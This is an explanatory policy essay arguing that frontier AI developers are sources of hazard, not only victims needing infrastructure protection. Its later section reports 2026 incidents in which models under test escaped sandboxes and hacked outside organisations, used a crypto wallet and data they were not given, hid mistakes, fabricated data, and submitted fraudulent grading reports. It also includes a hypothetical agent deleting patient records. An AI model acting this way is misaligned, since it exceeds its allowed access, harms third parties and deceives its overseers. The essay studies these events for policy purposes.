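# Frontier AI developers as sources of hazard rather than victims needing protection

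## How governments protect privately owned infrastructure

Critical infrastructure protection is the set of policies by which a government and the operators of vital systems, such as power grids, waterworks, banks and ports, defend those systems together. In the United States, private companies own much of this infrastructure, and the federal government protects it mainly by helping the owners. It warns them about attackers, gives them advice and free security services, and plans with them for emergencies. This voluntary part of the policy can be called cooperative defence.

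Some groups now want the government to extend this approach to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, treating them as critical infrastructure too. Critics object that these companies create much of the danger themselves, and that other people would bear most of the loss. Judging that objection requires knowing what cooperative defence involves and what its designers assumed about the companies it protects.

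### What the law covers

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, the counterterrorism law passed after the attacks of 11 September (42 U.S.C. 5195c). The term covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, economic security, public health or safety, or any combination of these. The definition is based only on the harm from losing a system, so a plant that poisons its neighbours while running normally is not critical for that reason.

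The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for Congress, traces this way of thinking to the Second World War, when Allied planners looked for the few industrial sites whose loss would cripple the enemy's war economy. In the 1990s, American officials looked for such sites in their own country.

Presidential directives divide US critical infrastructure into 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, and water. One or more federal agencies are responsible for each sector. The Treasury, for example, is responsible for finance, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security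 Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is responsible for eight sectors and coordinates work across all 16.

Designation, a government's formal listing of an industry or company as critical infrastructure, has never been very exact. Companies largely decide for themselves whether they belong to a sector. When DHS asked the states to nominate individual assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later classified list with stricter thresholds held 1,404 entries in May 2021. *Critical Risks*, an early 2024 Mercatus Center essay that warns against basing AI regulation on this framework, attributes its breadth to its original purpose. The system's designers wanted information from as many industries as possible. Broad categories do little harm for that purpose but are a poor basis for regulation, since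 the commercial facilities sector alone includes casinos, hotels and some two million office buildings and shopping centres.

### Why partnership came before regulation

President Clinton set up a commission in 1996 to study the country's critical infrastructure, with particular attention to new threats from computer networks. In 1998 he acted on the commission's 1997 report by issuing Presidential Decision Directive 63 (PDD-63), which gave federal agencies five years to eliminate any significant vulnerability to physical or cyber attack. The directive gave agencies little power to compel owners to act. Where feasible, agencies were to "avoid outcomes that increase government regulation or expand unfunded government mandates". Owners remained responsible for assessing the risk to their own assets and paying to reduce it.

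The choice made sense given how officials saw the situation. Private companies owned much of the infrastructure, so little could be done to protect it without their staff and money. The danger came from outside, from hostile states, terrorists and criminals. The government knew more about the attackers and the companies knew more about their own pumps and networks, so they had an obvious reason to share information. The two sides also seemed to want the same thing. When substations fail, the power company loses revenue and the state loses a working region, so neither has to force the other to care about keeping the power on.

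After Hurricane Katrina broke the New Orleans levees in 2005, policy moved towards an "all-hazards" approach that covered storms, accidents and equipment failure as well as terrorism. President Obama made this approach official in a 2013 directive. Policy still largely treated operators as potential victims who needed help to withstand these hazards.

CISA still chooses its partners on this reasoning. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) describes how the agency chose roughly 100 companies for a new round of talks on hardening their systems. A government working group first identified the companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and safety, and national security. CISA then compared that list with five to six years of intelligence on what hostile hackers appeared to value, and began with the companies that appeared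 in both. As the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, described the method, it does not take into account the harm a company could cause by its own conduct.

Many operators are victims who want help. The Water Watch Center opened in August 2026, after Iran-linked cyberattacks and other technical problems at water utilities around the country. Teale (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* that more than 100 water systems had contacted the center by late November.

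### The tools of cooperative defence

The oldest tools are the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which grew out of PDD-63. An ISAC is an independent body, usually for one sector, that keeps an operations centre, runs exercises and warns its members about new threats. Members are expected to report what they see on their own networks, but nobody can make them. The OECD pointed out in 2019 that this invites free-riding, because a company can benefit from other members' warnings without sharing its own problems. Results have varied. A panel chartered by Congress found the centres "still embryonic" in 2000. The food industry's centre closed in 2008 for lack of active users and did not return under that name until 2023. The national council of ISACs listed 24 members in July 2025, but the ISAC that serves state and local governments had by then lost federal money worth half its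 operating budget for the rest of that fiscal year.

A company that tells its competitors or the government about an attack also takes a legal risk. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk. It is a liability shield, a law that protects companies from lawsuits or penalties over specified conduct, in this case sharing cyber threat indicators with the federal government or other companies. These indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) notes that the protection extends to antitrust law, under which talks between competitors can look like collusion. The act does not require companies to share anything.

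The information-sharing act's ten-year term ran out at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since alternated between short renewals and lapses. The latest extension, in a stopgap funding bill, lasts until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) described the deadlock in early November. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee in charge, wants new limits on how officials deal with social media companies before he agrees to a long renewal. The damage looks modest so far. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that trade threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much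 change" in sharing, although the uncertainty may have kept newcomers away.

Under an older law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can tell DHS about its weak points or past incidents in good faith, and DHS keeps the information confidential as "protected critical infrastructure information". The information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and neither officials nor private plaintiffs may use it directly in a civil suit without the company's consent. The act has no expiry date, and the programme was still running in March 2026.

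Government and companies meet through advisory councils, but this system broke down for more than a year. DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023) dates the old framework, CIPAC, to 24 March 2006. The department exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally requires advisory bodies to meet in public. Each sector had one council of companies and trade associations and another of government agencies. The companies' councils chose their own members and ran their own affairs. The two councils could meet in private to discuss vulnerabilities and agree on advice to the government. Companies that took part were asked to give their time and speak candidly.

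DHS ended CIPAC on 13 March 2025 with little explanation. The councils could still meet, but they had lost the legal protection for private talks with officials. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that some sectors stopped raising certain sensitive matters with the government. This happened while Chinese hackers were trying to gain lasting access to American infrastructure, partly so that they could disrupt services in a future crisis, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

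CIPAC's replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived on 1 July 2026. It runs for two years at a time, with no limit on renewals. It keeps the sector councils and adds cross-sector councils for threats that many sectors share, industry councils for businesses that span several sectors, and regional councils. In CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official welcomed the wider scope because a flaw in one cloud service can now hurt hospitals, pipelines and banks on the same day. ANCHOR-CI keeps the exemption from the open-meeting law. The official says people often wrongly assume that this also exempts records from freedom-of-information requests, but ANCHOR-CI's records are subject to them, as CIPAC's were.

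Two other changes matter more for the relationship between companies and the state. Under CIPAC, the industry councils largely governed themselves. CISA must now approve the councils, their leaders and their members, and its director can appoint further participants, as Kelly Rae Murray, a former senior CISA official for chemical security, explained in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. The new framework also lacks the old one's liability protections. Errol Weiss of the health sector's ISAC told Smart Cities Dive that those protections had made candid conversation possible.

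CISA also offers free services. It scans for weaknesses, monitors networks for intruders, tracks threats, supplies self-assessment tools and sends advisers to operators who ask for them. Operators need do little more than sign up and let outsiders look at their systems. Designation as a critical infrastructure sector improves access to this kind of help. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence among the benefits, often free of charge.

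It is less certain how much of this the agency can still deliver. Press reports in spring 2025 suggested that up to a third of its staff might leave, and the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut its full-time workforce from 3,294 to 2,324. Congressional committees wanted to spend more than the administration requested. The strategic plan that the agency issued in October gives special attention to supply chains and mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). Some of the largest operators, including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy, had already helped found an Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that some operators were losing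 faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help at the time.

The last tool is mandatory incident reporting, which is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require companies in all 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA's draft rule of April 2024 would cover companies above a certain size, on the reasoning that attackers are more likely to target large ones and that the consequences are worse when they do. Companies would report what others have done to them, which would help the government see a spreading attack early and warn other companies. The requirement takes effect only after CISA issues a final rule. In February 2026, DHS was still announcing public meetings on how to lighten the burden, and the rule remained unfinished when the Congressional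 Research Service reviewed it in March.

### Where the state gives orders

Governments have never relied purely on voluntary measures to protect private infrastructure. Nuclear plants have long had their own security rules, as did some chemical plants until 2023. Pipelines moved from voluntary standards to binding rules. The US Transportation Security Administration had held the power to regulate pipeline security since 2002, but for many years it preferred to help operators write voluntary standards. In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline Company with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency then issued directives that required pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, name a coordinator to deal with the government, and hand over the results of risk assessments.

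Other rich countries mix help and compulsion in much the same way. The OECD's 2019 review found that most members favoured voluntary frameworks, but that these did not guarantee enough investment to reach the resilience governments wanted. Governments tend to impose mandates where an accident could be catastrophic and the public knows it, as with reactors, gas pipelines and airliners. Regulation does not seem to displace voluntary cooperation. In the American oil and gas industry, companies have worked hardest at voluntary standards offshore, where regulation is heavy, while the lightly regulated onshore business has produced nothing comparable. One industry is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that companies are more willing to cooperate voluntarily when they also face a regulator.

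It is unclear how well cooperative defence works, even for dams and banks. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that DHS did not systematically record whether companies improved their security after it surveyed them. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service still found few rigorous studies.

### External loss, and the newcomers

Drivers who could not fill their tanks in May 2021 had no say in how Colonial secured its computers. They suffered an external loss, the part of a harm that falls on people other than the company that could have prevented it. Economists call this an "externality". For example, if a restaurant never cleans its kitchen flue, a fire there could destroy both the kitchen and the flats upstairs. The risk of losing the kitchen gives the owner some reason to pay for cleaning, but the tenants' homes are an external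 loss, so the risk to them adds nothing to that incentive.

Every infrastructure operator can cause losses of this kind. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan forced the governor to plead with residents to turn down their heating, and carmakers temporarily stopped production. The utility paid for its damaged equipment and lost business, but not for the other losses. A 2011 study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that companies decided how much to spend on reducing risk mainly by their own costs and benefits, and that many operators thought the government would or should cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack on their facilities. An academic survey cited in the same briefing concluded that collaboration suits cases where "harms are more divisible and isolated with respect to their impacts". In other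 words, the owner and the state are most likely to want the same thing when most of the damage falls on the owner.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. These models are software that has learned from enormous quantities of text and other data to write, program, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues for designation because only a handful of companies build the models on which other industries rely, so a flaw in one model can spread into many products. AI has no sector of its own, and DHS's advisory board on AI safety and security disappeared along with CIPAC in 2025. But ANCHOR-CI's members can include companies in emerging industries, according to AFCEA, a defence and technology association, and Matt Hayden,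 a former DHS official, told CyberScoop that the CISA director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. A frontier AI developer could therefore enter cooperative defence without a new law or a seventeenth sector.

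## Target or source of hazard: the distinction and the argument

A company is a target if an outside attacker harms it or uses it to harm others. It is a source of hazard if its own activity can harm others even when nobody attacks it. For example, a bank is a target when hackers steal its customers' money and a source of hazard when it loses that money on reckless loans.

In a glossary of risk terms for its own staff, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2010) defined a target as something "chosen by an adversary to be impacted by an attack" and a hazard as any "natural or man-made source or cause of harm or difficulty". Accidental hazards arise from negligence, error or unintended failure, and the department's example is a chemical storage tank in a loading area without a concrete barrier. OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, defines a hazard as "a potential source of harm",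 which is wide enough to cover products, substances, processes and premises.

Whether someone acted deliberately does not determine whether a company is the target or the source of a hazard. A plant manager who skips an inspection to save money acts deliberately but means no harm. For this reason, Jore (2019), in *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety*, proposed using malice to distinguish security from safety, so that security deals with people who intend harm and safety deals with harm that nobody intended.

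### Three tests

A company is a source of hazard to the extent that it would still endanger other people if there were no hackers, spies, thieves or saboteurs, because the remaining danger would come from the company itself.

How a government should respond to the danger also depends on who bears the loss and who can lower the risk most cheaply. A company that bears most of the loss has its own reasons to be careful, so advice may be enough. The state should track foreign intelligence services because a water utility cannot, but the utility is the one that can check its own valves.

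The table below applies these tests to six kinds of company. The entries are rough judgements about a typical firm. The last two columns cover only the danger that would remain if there were no attackers.

| Company | Danger from attackers | Danger without attackers | Who bears most of that loss | Who can lower that risk most cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water utility | Hackers stop the pumps | Staff add the wrong dose of chemicals | Customers | The utility |
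| Bank | Thieves empty accounts | Reckless loans go bad | Shareholders, then depositors and taxpayers | The bank |
| Dam | Saboteurs open the gates | The wall fails | People downstream | The owner |
| Chemical plant | Terrorists blow up a tank | A tank leaks | Workers and neighbours | The owner |
| Software maker | Spies hide code in an update | A faulty update crashes computers | Customers | The maker |
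| Frontier AI developer | Thieves copy a dangerous model | A model causes harm by itself | Customers and strangers | The developer |

Every company in the table is both a target and a source of hazard. DHS's example risk profile, for a hydroelectric plant, lists structural failure and mechanical malfunction alongside sabotage and terrorism. So the fact that AI developers are targets too proves little. The dispute is about how much of the danger comes from each role, and whether tools that reduce one kind of danger also reduce the other.

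*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favours leaving much of AI governance to private bodies, yet it supports the claim that only AI developers can lower the risk cheaply. It lists safety tasks "for which only a frontier model developer could take primary responsibility", including checking training data for security vulnerabilities and finding ways to keep models under control. Developers that publish their models for anyone to download are an exception. They often cannot monitor how people use the models, so they can reduce the risk most cheaply before release.

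Misuse by customers is harder to classify. Suppose a criminal pays for access to an AI model and uses it to write code for an attack on a hospital. The developer resembles a target because the danger would not exist without criminals, but it also resembles a source of hazard because nobody attacked it and its service did what the customer asked. The developer is mainly a target if the criminal used deception to get past good safeguards, and is better called a source of hazard if it never built any. Patients bear the loss in both cases, and the developer can probably reduce the risk more cheaply than thousands of hospitals acting separately.

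Two AI companies can also have opposite roles in the same event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had directed the models to do this, so OpenAI was the source of hazard and Hugging Face was the target. OpenAI then enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that offers the defensive capabilities of the same models. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called this a "sales funnel".

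This complicates the case for protecting AI developers as one sector. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that the AI sector "must be protected as a whole" because its weaknesses extend across companies and no company can defend against them alone. That is a good reason to share warnings about a flaw in software that many developers use, but it does not show how the sector's other members, or anyone outside it, would be protected from a developer's own models.

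### Two imaginary developers

Real developers are both targets and sources of hazard, so it helps to imagine companies that are only one or the other. The first, Fortress, is perfectly secure against outsiders, who cannot tamper with its computers, bribe its staff or steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Fortress sells its newest model as an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by itself with software tools. A hospital group asks the agent to cut the group's data storage costs, and the agent deletes thousands of patient records that it wrongly classifies as duplicates.

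Cooperative defence would do little to prevent this. CISA's scans would find no way into Fortress's network, and its intelligence reports would describe attackers who cannot get in. CyberScoop lists help with "operational continuity" among the benefits of designation, which here could mean helping to keep a faulty agent online. Information sharing might do more good, since Fortress could warn other developers about the fault. But Fortress would have to report its own mistake, which is harder to volunteer than news of an attack by someone else.

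Fortress itself could have saved the records by testing the agent more thoroughly, restricting what it could delete, or making it ask a person before taking any irreversible step. A security adviser looking for intruders might also have noticed that the agent had far more access than it needed. Protection can therefore help a little against a source of hazard, but any such benefit is a by-product.

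Fortress could also cause harm before it sold anything, because developers use their newest models internally. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that policy largely overlooks this risk. Companies test models before public release, but they may already have used them internally for some time. She suggests running the same tests regularly, perhaps every quarter, on each company's best internal models. She also points out that no frontier-model policy then in place would have forced anyone to disclose the July break-in.

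The second company, Sieve, has terrible security, but its model could not hurt anyone. Thieves copy the model, and a rival starts selling the same service for less. Sieve's shareholders lose money, and its staff may lose their jobs.

Cooperative defence works as intended in this case, because Sieve wants help, knows too little about the thieves and will act on a good warning. It is less clear why taxpayers should pay for that help, since Sieve already has good reason to buy better security. Carr (2016), in *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, asks whether national cyber security amounts to a "business subsidy" when it protects companies that contribute little to the cost. A government might answer that it wants to keep the technology from a rival country. It might also worry that attackers would alter the model instead of copying it. ARI warns of AI systems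 that appear to perform well while malicious code spreads through them, and in that case Sieve's customers would also suffer.

If Sieve had a dangerous model, theft of its weights could harm people with no connection to the company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power. This is the best argument for cooperative defence of AI developers, because the government also protects the public when it helps to stop a thief.

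In this case, Sieve will also probably spend too little on security if left to itself. It will pay to protect the model's value to the company, but it would not bear the loss if thieves used the model to harm strangers. Carr describes the same problem among ordinary infrastructure operators, who expect the government to deal with organised crime, terrorists and hostile states. So even a developer that is purely a target may need a rule requiring it to secure its model adequately.

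### The argument, premise by premise

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument for treating frontier AI developers as sources of hazard. Its parts come from different authors, some of whom might reject the rest. Put together, the argument is:

1. Governments designed cooperative defence for targets that share the state's interest.
2. Frontier AI developers are, to a large extent, sources of hazard.
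3. A source of hazard that does not bear the loss will do too little about it voluntarily.
4. Tools made for targets can weaken a source's incentives further.
5. Self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules for itself and enforces them on itself, if anyone enforces them at all, has a poor record with hazards.

Therefore, frontier AI developers need binding duties.

**Shared interests (premise 1).** The premise is mainly a claim about history, and the documents support it. Carr studied American and British cyber-security strategies and interviewed people in government and industry. She found that the language of partnership "implies a shared purpose and shared interests". In practice, governments treated cyber security as a public good, while companies treated it as a matter of money and reputation. The designers' assumption was therefore doubtful even for power and water companies.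 Carr cites a 2010 federal audit of five sectors in which information technology, the sector closest to AI, was the only one that showed little or no commitment to carrying out agreed plans and recommendations.

The official criteria for designation reflect the same assumption. According to ARI, CISA has proposed four: that the sector consists of assets or systems with a common function, that its disruption would be debilitating for the country, that existing rules leave a gap in managing its risks, and that coordination with government would bring real benefits. The only harm named in these criteria is harm from disrupting the sector. However, the criterion about gaps in existing rules could cover dangers the sector itself creates.

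However, infrastructure policy has become less voluntary. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad international shift towards enforceable duties. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act of 2018 covers 11 sectors and requires operators to register assets, report cyber incidents and manage risks from suppliers, staff and physical hazards as well as hackers. Britain and the European Union have moved in the same direction. Treating AI developers as critical infrastructure in such countries could therefore place binding duties on them. But duties written to keep a service secure and running would not necessarily have stopped Fortress's agent from deleting records.

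Toner comes closest to directly stating premise 2, that AI developers are sources of hazard. She compares them with laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, finance companies that trade billions of dollars and chemical plants that use toxic substances, and thinks this comparison is better than the usual one with software vendors. In each case, work inside the company is itself risky, and governments oversee that work as well as the products.

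Evidence can show whether AI models cause harm when no attacker is involved. Deciding whether "to a large extent" is accurate takes judgement, because the most serious dangers on both sides have not happened yet. Much of the disagreement over the argument comes from which of these dangers people fear more. Those who mainly fear that a hostile state will steal a powerful model will see developers chiefly as targets, while those who mainly fear models that act against their makers' wishes will see developers chiefly as sources of hazard.

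**Too little care (premise 3).** Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies invest too little in the ability to withstand failures, because they profit from speed and market share while the benefits of that ability go to society as a whole. Competition adds to the problem because, according to *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model*, a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later and loses customers. An essay in Lawfare likewise places a collective action problem "at the heart of AI risk", because each company might prefer that all of them were more careful, but none wants to go first.

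Developers do bear some of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay for the damage they caused. It also warns that an AI disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident could devastate the whole industry, which gives every developer a reason to prevent one. But that reason is weaker than it looks, because the company that caused the disaster would share the reputational damage with its competitors. The same study considers courts unlikely to hold developers liable for some harms that arise when many AI agents interact, because it is hard to show which agent caused the harm.

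How much companies spend on safety and how they respond to the prospect of paying for damage are factual questions. Whether they spend "too little" also depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept in return for the benefits of AI.

**Weaker incentives (premise 4).** This premise has the least support from published work on AI. Confidentiality illustrates the reasoning most clearly. When a power company tells DHS how hackers got in, keeping the report out of a civil suit spares the company, which is the victim, further trouble. If the same protection covered a developer's report on its own faulty model, people harmed by the model could find it harder to win compensation. The developer would then have less reason to prevent the next fault.

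The claim is empirical, but the word "can" makes it easy to satisfy. A protection might weaken a developer's incentives slightly and still be worthwhile if it brought the government information it would otherwise never see. Policymakers would need to know the size of both effects, but there is little direct experience to draw on because AI has no sector of its own.

**A poor record (premise 5).** This premise concerns what happened when hazardous industries wrote their own rules. It is narrower and easier to check than Tom Wheeler's general claim in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself." Wheeler applies that claim to frontier developers in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. Calling the record "poor" still requires a comparison, either with no rules at all or with the regulation that a real government would have managed to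 write and enforce.

Some developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and accountability mechanisms. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, proposed an independent organisation, with industry backing and federal oversight, that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Walker compares this approach with how other critical sectors are managed.

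Both the Lawfare essay and *Adapting financial regulation's institutional model* recommend a model that falls between Google's proposal and direct government regulation. In American finance, a private body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers under federal supervision. A similar body for AI could require developers to let outside experts look for weaknesses in their models by attacking them before release. This would be a kind of self-regulation, but members could not decline to follow the rules, whereas under Google's proposal a developer could apparently refuse an audit.

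Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because they show only that voluntary measures will fall short. A case for binding duties also requires that some government could write good rules, enforce them and do more good than harm. Mengesha notes the worry that regulation might drive innovation abroad. Officials may also know too little about the newest models to write sensible requirements. These objections apply to particular duties as much as to the whole idea, and they are weaker against modest duties, such as reporting incidents.

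### A strong and a weak version

In the strong version of the argument, governments should not extend cooperative defence to frontier AI developers, because it would treat the cause of a danger as its victim and could make the danger worse. In the weak version, developers can have threat intelligence, free scans and a seat on a council, as long as they also have binding duties towards the people their models might harm.

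Supporters of the weak version need to show only that developers are sources of hazard, that developers will do too little voluntarily, and that self-regulation will not fill the gap. They need not claim that protection does damage. The strong version depends heavily on that claim, which has the least evidence of any of the premises.

The examples of imaginary developers also support the weak version. In Fortress, protection misses the danger almost completely, but the scan is useless rather than harmful. Sieve with a dangerous model is a serious problem for the strong version, because a government that refused to warn Sieve about thieves would put the public at risk. Cooperation also does not have to replace regulation. Carr cites Pauline Vaillancourt Rosenau, who argued in 1999 that public–private partnerships do not necessarily reduce regulation. Where a company's interests conflict with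 a goal such as care for the vulnerable, the government must still monitor and regulate the company so that profit does not come first.

Supporters of the strong version could object that cooperative defence comes as a package, in which a company gets the warnings but may also get legal protection, private meetings with officials and a say in the advice the government receives. That objection applies only to particular parts of the package, because a government can give a developer intelligence about thieves without protecting it from lawsuits.

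## Harm that starts with the developers

By the end of 2026 there was enough evidence to test the claim that frontier AI developers are largely sources of hazard. Their models can harm outsiders in three ways. A model can cause an accident while its developer is still training or testing it, and the evidence is best for this kind of harm. People can misuse a model after its release. And a model can do useful work that disrupts other people's systems as a side effect, for example by finding software flaws faster than anyone can safely repair them.

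### Accidents in development

Before releasing a new model, developers run it on training tasks and test it for dangerous skills such as hacking. They often do this without the safeguards included in customers' versions, because they want to find the limits of what the model can do. The test environment is supposed to isolate the model from the outside world. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that models under test had left such environments and got into other organisations' systems without direction from any outside attacker.

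The worst known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the models searched other companies' servers for answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the intrusion to 10 July. Most of the agents already had answers that would have passed, so breaking in did not raise their scores.

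Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, announced that an AI agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself but did not know whose system was responsible, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Its staff also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work, so the staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers.

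OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible when its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and by 21 July the company had told both Hugging Face and the public. That was quick, but OpenAI could have found out much earlier. One of its teams had seen an agent get onto the internet without permission in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the agents' activity was, and the tests resumed. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, identifies another missed chance described in OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and staff traced it to the right test, but the person on call advised that there was no need to stop.

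In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services during the incident. OpenAI led the investigation into its own conduct, and the security firm CrowdStrike checked its version of events. METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI models, examined the models' behaviour and published a separate report on 26 August. Johnson (2026) points out in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that developers control the scope, terms and timing of such outside reviews.

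The second case took much longer to come to light. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after a search of records from billions of training and test runs.

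On 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, about the break-in. That was 83 days after it happened and at least four weeks after OpenAI's staff had written it up. OpenAI emailed the notice at 2.42 am Australian time to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia opened it the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived, so part of the delay occurred within the Australian government.

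OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The government still set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised how OpenAI had handled the matter (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

OpenAI now publishes cases in which its models acted without permission or tried to deceive. It had published 19 by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and the company learned of them or disclosed them only months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had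 not given it. In the October case, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

Some of these 19 cases may not have affected anyone outside OpenAI. The first six, published in September, included attempts to hide mistakes and fabricate data. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and the number of cases depends on what it looked for and chose to publish, so the number doesn't show how often such things happen. In early October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there were more to come but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

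The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs, which found break-ins at three organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software online, and 15 real systems ran it before the site's own security removed it about an hour later. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

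Google's Gemini model hacked three other companies in May. Google learned of the hacks in late July but felt it did not have to disclose them publicly, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). It did contact the companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the hacks only after the Wall Street Journal had the story.

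The table compares the dates in these four disclosures.

| Incident | Break-in | Developer found out | Victims told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, one not yet reached | 30 July |
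| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Late July or later | 18 September |

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into one outside organisation. Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question how the company contained its models, watched for unusual activity and decided when to test with weaker safeguards.

The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta all happened in tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular, and in each case the model had internet access that the test was not supposed to allow, so they are not independent evidence. Meta blamed Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it was making its fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A single fault in a contractor's tests may be weak evidence of how careful each developer is, but it shows how one mistake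 can let several companies' models into third parties' systems.

The danger can also come from government testing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government, had an incident during one of its own tests. It had deliberately allowed internet access, so the model did not escape. Even so, the institute had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without the model being specifically prompted. The hazard therefore comes from running a very capable model without its usual safeguards, whoever does it. Frontier developers do this most because they build the models.

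### Were these ordinary security failures?

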